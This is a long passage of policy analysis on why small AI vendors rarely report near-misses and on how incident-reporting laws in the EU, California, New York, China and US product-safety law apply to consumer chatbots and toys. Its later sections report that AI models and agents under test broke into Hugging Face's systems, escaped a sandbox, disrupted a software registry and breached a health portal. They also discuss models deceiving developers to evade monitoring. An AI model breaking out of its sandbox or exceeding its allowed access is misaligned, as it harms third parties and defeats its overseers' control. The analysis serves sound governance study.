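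Even a vendor that has a record of the conversation may be unable to explain it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that a company renting a model over the internet may not get all the safeguards in the developer's own app and becomes responsible for adding its own. Missing safeguards could explain why the Pak'nSave meal-bot wrote a bleach recipe that ChatGPT refused to write. The same paper found little or no published research on how widely or how well vendors add such safeguards. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that developers can also change a model without notifying the companies that use it. A vendor might see a dangerous answer on Monday, fail to reproduce it on Friday and never learn whether its own instructions or an unannounced update caused it, which would leave it with little to report.

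*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from practitioners. The researchers interviewed 16 people who build software on models trained by others, and surveyed 86. Most were well aware that AI components fail, but they often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. Their main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidelines and policies. They also struggled with poor documentation and weak methods for monitoring a product after launch. Because the study was about preventing failures, its results help explain why a programmer might overlook or misread a near-miss, but not why a company that understood one would not report it.

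### What an admission can cost

After bad publicity, FoloToy went a week without sales and lost access to OpenAI's models. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) counts the loss of an essential outside model, alongside major outages, among the AI incidents serious enough for companies to disclose to investors. A vendor with one product built on one model might have to close if it lost that model. OpenAI was responding to a public report and might treat a private admission more leniently, but a vendor considering one has to guess how OpenAI would respond.

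Fear of investors is harder to document. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) cites capital-markets research showing that managers may delay bad news or disclose it selectively. A start-up that needs new funding within the year is presumably at least as tempted, but this is an inference from larger firms.

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes companies' failure to share their incidents in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database to legal risk. A detailed, honest account of how a product caused harm, he says, is just what an injured person's lawyer would ask a court to make the company hand over. He points to a jury's decision in March 2026 that Meta and Google were liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about two thousand similar suits waiting. His account draws on experience and conversations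 rather than a survey, and it mainly concerns large companies.

A near-miss leaves no injured person to bring a claim, so a record of it does the vendor no harm at first. If the same fault later hurts somebody, however, the record is evidence that the vendor knew about it. A clearer description of the danger is more useful to the engineer's colleagues but also more damaging in court.

Many companies get around this, McGregor writes, by collecting "incident analogues" such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". He advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase liability. This advice suits companies that have in-house lawyers, but a vendor with six employees may find it simpler not to record incidents at all.

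Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that reporting reduces legal risk. A company in court has to show it acted reasonably, she said, and taking part in shared monitoring and making improvements is documented evidence of care. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the same outlet that reporting could lead to litigation. They could both be right about different records, since a record of a fault helps a company if it went on to repair the fault and hurts it otherwise. A small vendor that cannot retrain its model and is waiting for the developer to act is more likely to have records of unrepaired faults.

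Contract secrecy is the least documented of these reasons. Agreements between a developer, a vendor and a retailer may forbid them to reveal technical details, and a vendor may not know whether such a clause covers a bad answer. Pak'nSave named no developer when it launched the meal-bot, and OpenAI did not disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, but neither fact shows that a contract required silence. Confidentiality clauses are common in business, but it is unknown how often they stop an AI vendor from reporting a near-miss.

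### Nobody to tell, and competitors who benefit

A vendor that accepted these risks would still need somewhere to send its report. Agarwal and Nene found that neither the AI Incident Database nor the similar AIAAIC repository offered any incentive to report, and both publish what they accept. The non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can report confidentially, but according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, it is meant for malicious acts such as model tampering and voice cloning. That purpose does not cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a toy bear telling a child where to find knives.

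Companies share security problems more readily than safety problems. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk at a US government workshop, explains that firms already work together on security, whereas safety data can also be used as evidence in product liability claims. The talk also treats misuse as a security problem whenever a hosted model was not supposed to answer the request. By that definition, Pak'nSave's owner could have reported the bleach recipe as a security incident, because the company had rules against ingredients that aren't food. A child drifting into an inappropriate subject while chatting with a toy would be harder to classify this way.

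The developer is in some ways the best recipient of a vendor's report, since only the developer can retrain the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes commitments by developers to give the companies that build on their models clear channels for reporting incidents. But the developer can also cut off the vendor's access to the model.

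Most of the benefit of a report goes to other firms. An account of FoloToy's repair might have helped a rival toy maker such as GoLabs, but FoloToy would have earned nothing from it and lost whatever advantage it had from selling a safer bear. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about AI, because it applies to any lesson that one firm pays to learn and others can copy for free.

### Four disclosures out of 307

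The best figures on how often companies stay silent about AI incidents come from large companies. Chincholikar and Chawla took 1,389 entries from the AI Incident Database, dated from 2019 to 2026, and matched 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of major events that each company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over the following 12 months.

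| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related lawsuit or investigation only | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. In the rest, it matched just one of them. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring its driverless-car company, Cruise. The sample included 57 errors by generative AI, the group closest to the meal-bot and the bear. The filings did not identify any of these errors or any legal consequence of them.

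The result is fairly reliable. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures they had missed. They also rechecked the three cases in the second row and moved one to the first, which raises the count of specific disclosures from four to five. *Whose Risks Count?* uses a larger sample from three databases, in which companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves, or 1.7%.

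One would expect these companies to disclose the most. They have legal departments, they publish on a fixed schedule, and the incidents were already public, so silence concealed little. But securities law requires them to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad answer from a chatbot is unlikely to move Alphabet's share price. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their figures do not show that any company broke the law. They also did not search company websites or blogs, so a candid post-mortem published there would not have counted. The study does show that general disclosure duties bring very few AI incidents into the filings, even for well-staffed companies.

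One study cannot measure small vendors because it excluded 243 incidents involving private companies and another 400 in which the organisation could not be identified with enough confidence. An incident involving a company like FoloToy would fall into one of those groups. Private companies are not necessarily small, though. *Whose Risks Count?* found that 6,771 of 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the SEC, and that OpenAI, which is private, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

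The database also relies on press reports, so it omits any near-miss that a vendor noticed, fixed and never mentioned. The true disclosure rate for near-misses could be far below 1.3%, but no study of public incidents can measure it.

One comparison is slightly more relevant to small vendors. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, companies had warned investors about the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents when they supplied the AI system, but in 24% when they used someone else's. A company that rents its model may know less about what can go wrong. Chincholikar and Chawla found the opposite pattern in specific disclosures, with two among the 14 incidents where the company had only deployed the system and none among the 58 where it had only developed it. They treat this as a hypothesis to test because reclassifying a single case can remove the pattern.

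### Why silence can be the cheaper choice

Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing a near-miss would cost a vendor $200,000 in sales. If the vendor stays silent, there is a 5% chance that a tester or journalist exposes the fault, which would cost it $1 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $50,000, so the vendor is better off financially if it doesn't publish, even though other firms would gain $500,000 by learning to avoid the same fault.

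| Vendor's choice | Expected cost to the vendor | Gain to other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Stay silent | $50,000 | None |
| Report confidentially | $55,000 | Up to $500,000 |
| Report confidentially, with a safe harbour | $45,000 | Up to $500,000 |

The vendor saves $150,000 by staying silent instead of publishing. But its silence leaves all the firms together $350,000 worse off, because publishing brings them a net gain of $300,000 and silence a net loss of $50,000. The vendor would prefer to publish only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20%. PIRG's testers may have raised that chance for talking toys, but few other small products get so much attention.

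A confidential report is much cheaper. If it takes $5,000 of staff time and nobody outside the receiving body learns the vendor's name, the vendor loses no sales. It still has no reason to report, because it would spend $5,000 and face the same expected loss of $50,000 as before. A safe harbour, a legal promise to reduce specified penalties for events that a company reports, could change that. If it lowered the expected loss to $40,000, reporting would cost the vendor $45,000 in total, $5,000 less than staying silent.

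That margin is thin. A 2.5% chance that the report leaks and costs the vendor $200,000 in sales would wipe it out.

A vendor with only $300,000 in assets cannot lose $1 million, so its expected cost from staying silent is only $15,000. A safe harbour that removed the same proportion as before, a fifth, would save it $3,000, less than the cost of the report. A company with little to lose has less reason to protect itself from such losses, even when its product is just as dangerous as a larger company's.

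Vendors could all gain by agreeing to share. Suppose ten vendors each have one near-miss of this kind, and each receives an equal part of the benefit from the other nine's reports. If all ten publish, each pays $200,000 and receives $500,000, a net gain of $300,000. If none publishes, each has an expected loss of $50,000. But a vendor that keeps quiet while the others publish gains $450,000, so each is tempted to let the others publish first.

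### Pressure from other companies

Retailers, developers, customers and insurers could all make reporting more worthwhile for small vendors. Some have shown that they can get small vendors to act, but they have mostly not yet used that power to get near-misses reported.

Retailers have the most visible power over vendors. Amazon could use its new approval process for AI toys to ask applicants for a list of past near-misses and repairs, though it has not made clear whether it already does. App stores have similar power over companion apps, because a vendor that loses its listing loses most of its customers. Such a requirement would work best if stores did not treat a longer list as a sign of a worse product, since the vendor with the most entries may just have looked hardest for problems.

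Developers can enforce their terms of use, as OpenAI did against FoloToy. When enforcement follows public exposure, vendors have a reason to be careful but also a reason to hide mistakes. They would have less reason to hide them if the terms required vendors to report dangerous answers and protected those that did so promptly from suspension. OpenAI would also learn about failures it cannot see from its own servers.

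Large business customers can require vendors by contract to notify them of problems. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that when corporate users have to disclose problems, everyone further up the supply chain has an incentive to solve them first. He was drawing on cybersecurity and offered no measurements. His argument also depends on the customer's size, since a supermarket chain could demand notification from a small software firm but a parent buying a $99 bear cannot.

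Insurers have a strong motive to seek near-miss reports. Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* describes how losses from an AI failure can fall under several types of policy while developers, data providers and users dispute who caused it. Because so many companies depend on the same few models, one failure could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. An insurer that heard about a fault from one vendor could warn the rest. In the example above, a premium discount of a little more than $5,000 would pay for a confidential report, even without a safe harbour. However, this argument is inferred from what insurers stand to lose, and a vendor might reasonably fear that reporting would raise its premium instead.

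There is some evidence that a reputation for candour helps a company. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a finding that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that type of risk. The finding applies to listed companies and to general warnings, which are much easier to make than an admission that a toy discussed sex with a tester. OpenAI's longer post-mortem on the update that made ChatGPT flatter users also won praise from a well-known software developer, but readers already knew of ChatGPT. A small vendor's admission might be the first thing most customers learn about the company.

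Careful vendors share an interest in good records. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that without such records, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. Still, each careful vendor would prefer its competitors to supply the records.

### Who should report, and who would pay

If voluntary reporting fails for these reasons, one answer is to require it. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that injuries in US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. The parallel with near-misses is loose, because injuries are much easier to count than bad answers that a child ignored.

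Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting duties should extend beyond the largest developers. They were responding to New York's RAISE Act, which selects developers by how much money and computing power they put into training. One of their objections is that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, cannot observe what happens on other people's machines. They therefore want reporting to span the whole deployment supply chain. They mention University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads, which the models' developers would not see.

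The examples are mostly about AI agents and large-scale harm, but the argument also applies well to consumer products, because a vendor that runs its own copy of a model may be the only company that ever has a record of the conversation.

Matias and Zhang also argue that the New York law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting easier and strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They add that transparency efforts will be unreliable without agreed standards for reporting and analyzing incidents. With a standard form, a small vendor would at least know what to write.

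One objection to new duties is that they would burden small firms most, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance cost $50,000 a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a vendor that earns $500,000 and 0.01% for one that earns $500 million. Thierer warned Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and would collect information of little use. He prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents, which would leave out most near-misses. The law firm Burgher Gray, in *New York’s RAISE Act* (2026), sees a risk of unintended consequences for emerging companies as well as large ones, even though the Act is aimed at large developers.

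Unclear duties make reporting more expensive, since a company must first work out whether they apply. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* suggests that legal uncertainty over the scope of the EU's rules may be part of the reason OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026. If OpenAI's lawyers can be unsure, a toy company without a lawyer will pay for advice or ignore the question. Exempting small firms would spare them the expense, but would also exempt many vendors whose near-misses nobody else can see.

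Cheaper reporting would answer much of this objection, but it probably isn't enough by itself. The AI Incident Database already has a free web form, and vendors hardly use it. In the invented example, the $5,000 for the report matters much less than the $200,000 in lost sales. A short form would help most if it came with confidentiality and some protection from penalties. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) likewise suggests that a channel that removes identifying details would let engineers describe failures without fear of repercussions.

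Researchers could ask small vendors how they would respond. ACT's *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* (2025) reports answers from 516 small American technology businesses about their adoption of AI and its benefits. Researchers could use a survey of that size to ask whether a product had given a dangerous answer in the past year, whether the company kept the conversation, and whom it told. Some vendors would not admit to a near-miss even anonymously, so the count would be too low, but vendors' reasons for keeping quiet would still be useful.

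## Reporting laws and the near-misses they leave out

Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents, which could overcome small vendors' reluctance to file them. But the main European and American laws apply mostly to companies that train very large models, and they usually require a report only after serious harm. They would not have required one about Pak'nSave's meal-bot or FoloToy's bear. China's rules and US product-safety law can apply before anyone is harmed.

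### Who must report, and when

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office |
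| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
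| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China, Interim Measures for generative AI services | Companies offering such services to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | The relevant government departments |

Both EU duties use the same definition of a serious incident, which excludes near-misses. As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, the incident must "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, a company has two days to report an infrastructure failure, ten to report a death and fifteen to report any other serious incident.

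Article 73 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI used in hiring, education or credit decisions. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later and can impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

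California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, which means roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
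- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Only the fourth can apply before any harm has occurred. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for a Washington think tank, they shorten the deadline but use much the same definition. An earlier version of New York's bill tied its definition to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

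The California legislature also narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the changes included excluding models below the computing threshold and raising the revenue line for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million. Large developers have extra duties, such as sending the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025).

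China's Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the fault (for example by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. These duties apply even if no one is injured, and regardless of the company's size or the computing power behind the model. In April 2026 China added separate rules for human-like interactive services, the category closest to companion apps and talking toys.

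The public and other companies learn very little from any of these reports. In California, members of the public can submit reports, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains, but they receive only an annual summary that combines all the cases. State officials may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, they are not allowed to share it with other developers exposed to the same failure. The EU treats incident reports as confidential, and China's Interim Measures do not provide for publishing them.

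### The three consumer cases under each law

Most of these duties took effect after the events, and the meal-bot operated only in New Zealand. The table therefore assumes that each law was in force at the time and that each product was available in the places the law covers.

| Law | Meal-bot | GPT-4o update | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | No | No |
| Article 55 | No | Not on the evidence of May 2025 | No |
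| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | No | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Unclear | Probably not | Probably, for the sexual content |

The meal-bot incident meets almost none of the tests for reporting. A recipe planner is not a high-risk use under the EU Act, Pak'nSave did not train the model, and nobody is known to have drunk the mixture. The answers in the European and American rows would probably have been the same even if a shopper had died. Article 73 would still not cover recipe planners. GPT-3.5, which reportedly powered the tool, was probably too small for Article 55, which presumes that a model is powerful enough if training it took more than 10^25 operations. One poisoning is also far below California's catastrophic threshold and does not involve stolen weights or loss of control. The laws therefore leave out some fatal incidents as well as near-misses.

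The GPT-4o update is a closer case, because OpenAI is the kind of company these laws target. It has not published how much computation it used to train GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the model exceeds either of the two thresholds. Even if it did, the update would not have met the harm test, because in May 2025 OpenAI knew of no death or serious injury caused by it, and Article 55 did not require the company to report excessive flattery. If evidence later showed that the model had contributed to a suicide, even indirectly, the EU definition would cover the death. California's would cover it only if the death also involved stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe. The deaths in the lawsuits over GPT-4o occurred separately over many months, so they do not count as a single catastrophe under California's law.

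Whether a company would have had to report the Kumma test results depends first on its size and role. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to model developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, so FoloToy, which sells the bear, would have had no duty to report. OpenAI and Mistral, whose models the bear used, would have had nothing to report because only adult testers had heard its responses. In the EU, a toy containing AI is high-risk only if toy-safety law requires an outside body to check it before sale, and manufacturers can often do the checks themselves. Even a high-risk toy would have to cause serious harm before Article 73 of the AI Act required a report.

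China's rules treat Kumma differently because obscene material is illegal there, whoever hears it. It is less clear whether the directions to knives and matches, the bleach recipe, and ChatGPT's praise for fasting would each be "illegal content", although the Measures prohibit providers from endangering people's physical or mental health. A reporting rule triggered by illegal content covers some near-misses, but also a great deal of political speech, because the prohibited content includes incitement to subvert state power. Vendors might reasonably be reluctant to keep good records for a regulator that also censors speech.

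### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was an incident rather than a near-miss because the intrusion succeeded. If the laws did not clearly require it to be reported, they are unlikely to require a report when a user ignores a dangerous answer.

An official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach fell outside three of the four categories because it caused no death, bodily injury or catastrophe.

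The fourth category, deception, is less clear. The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that this expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so one could argue that any deception of OpenAI during the test still counted. The deception must also show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". LawAI considers this a judgement that no developer can make with confidence, and a company that is unsure whether it has to report can easily decide that it doesn't.

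The law may also not have covered the model at all. LawAI notes that public data do not confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold will also become less useful as training methods improve. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, training efficiency usually doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a model at the threshold 16 months later with half the computation and would not have to file reports about it.

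A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of what the legislature passed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, was more worried about whether anyone was complying with the law. Because the state does not release individual reports, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a quiet year had few incidents or companies reported few of them.

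OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, although LawAI's analysis suggests that its duty to do so was doubtful. The only harm in the EU definition that plausibly fits is serious harm to property, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, contains similar wording, but neither text binds a court.

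The AI Act's reach over unreleased models is also uncertain. The Act generally applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI had not intended to release the model chiefly involved. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved and was released publicly on 9 July, during the episode. LawAI regards Sol's involvement as the more natural reason for a report. If Sol had also been unreleased, the case for a duty to report would have been weaker, even though Hugging Face would have suffered the same breach.

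Fischer and Presta wrote in November that the AI Office had found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But in early December a Commission spokesperson confirmed that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to Stanciuc, the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, with Anthropic's concerning similar breaches by its own models. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

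OpenAI did not treat every such event as reportable. In May 2026 its agents disrupted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. When OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian government health portal, it waited a month before writing to a general public inbox, Fischer and Presta reported. OpenAI later apologised for the delay.

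None of this brings consumer near-misses closer to meeting the EU's definition. The Commission's reading adds cyberattacks, which helps to cover agents that break into computers but not a toy bear that talks about matches. LawAI would also include near-misses that reveal a material increase in a model's systemic risk, and it lists harmful manipulation among those risks. A bad recipe still would not qualify, but a chatbot that flatters hundreds of millions of people might, although OpenAI could reply that it never meant to manipulate anyone.

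### Can a toy's speech be a product defect?

US product-safety law is broader than the AI laws because Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers of any size and does not require an injury. A company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company is unsure whether it must report, it may first take up to ten working days to investigate.

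The duty is therefore close to a near-miss law for physical goods. If a toy's battery overheats and a parent throws the toy into the garden before anyone is hurt, the maker may well have to report it. The duty is much less certain to apply when a toy tells a child where to find matches, and no published decision appears to address the question.

A children's toy that tells a child where to find knives and how to light a match is arguably defective under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations. They define a defect to include a fault that causes a failure or inadequacy in a product's function, and such a toy functions badly by any ordinary standard. They also recognise that unsafe instructions can make a well-built product defective. The danger would come about through the child's own actions, but that need not prevent the toy from counting as defective. Federal rules have long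 required child-resistant cigarette lighters because small children play with them.

One objection is that the bear supplies only words, not matches. The regulations on instructions mainly concern how to assemble or use the product itself, and a sentence can't injure a child directly, as a lighter can. American courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's ideas and expression were not a product for strict liability purposes. But in 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against Character.AI to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Both cases were about compensation, so neither determines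 when a company must report.

Kumma's advice about matches seems potentially reportable, because the missing safeguard was part of the toy's design and the possible injury was physical. The case for reporting the sexual conversations is weaker, since the Act deals with death, injury and illness. The case is weaker still for Pak'nSave's website and ChatGPT, because the Act covers articles that companies make or distribute for consumers, and online software does not easily fit that description.

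In Kumma's case, FoloToy put a bear back on sale before a ten-working-day investigation period would have ended. A report to the Commission would have given a description of the fault to a regulator that could ask for details of the repair. It is not known whether FoloToy or its American sellers filed such a report. The Act generally stops the Commission from publishing these reports unless it takes formal action, agrees a remedy with the company, has the company's consent or finds that public safety requires disclosure.

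These limits should make reporting less frightening for a small vendor, and the regulations let a company report without admitting that its product is defective. But the limits also mean that another toy maker would usually learn of the problem only from a recall notice. The Commission could help vendors considerably by stating whether a toy's conversation can be a defect. At present, a vendor without a lawyer would have little reason to think that a talking bear's answers could be defective, as its battery could.

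### Annual counts of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. It has no revenue or computing threshold, so it can apply to a company with three employees. It applies to whoever makes the chatbot available to Californians, whether or not they trained the model.

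From July 2027, these operators must send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must state how many times the chatbot referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe how the operator detects and responds to suicidal thoughts and how it stops the chatbot from discussing suicide inappropriately. The office will publish data from the reports on its website, without personal information.

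ChatGPT probably meets the definition, and Kumma may too. The law exempts simple voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response, and a talking bear is designed to do both. The law does not cover a recipe planner.

The count will show how often a safeguard operated, but not how often it failed. Suppose that, in 1,000 conversations where a user needs a referral, one app makes 900 referrals and another makes 100. Only those figures would be published, so a careless reader might conclude that the first app was more dangerous, even though it missed 100 people and the second missed 900.

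The state could improve the figures without changing who has to report, by also requiring operators to review a random sample of conversations and publish the share in which the chatbot missed a clear sign of suicidal intent or gave a bad reply. The sample would have to be large, because conversations involving suicidal intent are rare, and reviewing it would raise the privacy problems that OpenAI already faces. But an operator's description of its safeguards would be much more informative if the report also estimated how often they failed.

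### Near-miss coverage in 24 countries

The clearest international comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind it. The study uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 to grade 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, with five grades from S (the highest) to D.

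One of the indicators covers incident reporting and the sharing of near-misses. Only about a quarter of the countries, or roughly six, received an S or an A on it, the study's grades for "relatively stable arrangements". This was among the weakest results. About two-thirds received an S or an A for setting technical standards and for monitoring risk signals.

Even that quarter overstates how many countries collect near-misses, because a country can earn an A, or even the top grade of S, without collecting any. An A requires an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report and a public record that officials have handled at least one specific incident. An S also requires formal arrangements for passing on the information, and the country must either cover near-misses explicitly or have responded officially to an incident in one of the public databases.

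The study's method has other limits that affect this comparison. It counted only rules that specifically address AI, so the American duty to report hazardous products would not have helped the United States. It counted state laws for the whole country and EU law for France, Germany and Italy. It also recorded "no" whenever it found no public evidence, which is sensible for a survey but may be unfair to a government that publishes little. The study is good evidence that official reporting is uncommon, but weaker evidence about near-misses, because its indicator combines them with harm that has already happened.

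### Should a law wait for harm?

The first argument for harm-based thresholds is that they are clear. A company usually knows when someone has died or gone to hospital, but it can argue indefinitely about whether a bad answer might have hurt somebody. A clear duty also makes it fairer to punish a company that fails to report. The second argument is that harm-based thresholds keep the number of reports manageable. At the medical ratio of up to 300 near-misses for each harmful event, a regulator that receives ten reports of harm a year could receive 3,000 near-miss reports, or about twelve every working day.

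Small offices might not read every near-miss report, and companies might stop taking the reports seriously. Readers are likely to pay more attention to a short report about a stabbing or an explosion than to the two-hundredth report about a chatbot that mentioned bleach. Reason Foundation worries that even SB 53's existing duties could lead developers to produce paperwork without improving anyone's understanding of the risks.

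The main argument against waiting for harm is that harm often depends on luck. The meal-bot would have written the same recipe for a reader who recognised the gas and for one who did not, and the vendor could have fixed the same flaw after either event. A law that covers only the second case postpones the lesson until someone has been hurt. GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, is among those that want mandatory reporting to include near-misses. It argues for this in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, pointing out that the public learned of the recent breaches mainly from voluntary disclosures, the companies attacked, independent researchers and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

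However, reporting rules can be clear without depending on harm. LawAI recommends that California require developers to report certain observable events, such as unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights or a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. A developer can recognise these about as easily as an injury. LawAI would also require reports of near-misses and other events that the developer itself considers important for public safety. This second duty is easier to evade, since a company can decide that an event was unimportant, but it doesn't punish a company for failing to guess what a regulator would think.

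A company that must report problems only once it discovers them has a reason not to look for them. A vendor could delete its logs every night, report nothing and still comply. LawAI therefore pairs its wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. For a small vendor, this might mean little more than keeping and searching recent conversations.

California is likely to widen its law. Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026 in response to the incidents with runaway AI agents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). In November the state recommended expanding incident reporting and setting baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom then planned an order to let agencies start preparing for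 new rules before they pass (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). The recommendations mostly respond to powerful models that escape control, so they may do little for recipe planners and toys unless legislators add those products.

An observable trigger for reporting on consumer products could be the company's own decision to withdraw a product or restore an earlier version for safety reasons. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and FoloToy's suspension of sales would both have qualified, and neither company could have claimed to be unaware of its own decision. Companies would file few reports, each about a fault they had judged serious enough to act on. The rule would not have covered Pak'nSave's meal-bot, because the company kept it online. It might also tempt a vendor to leave a faulty product on sale to avoid reporting. Legislators could reduce that temptation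 by also requiring a report of any known dangerous fault, as product-safety law already does for batteries and small parts.

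## How aviation and medicine collect near-misses

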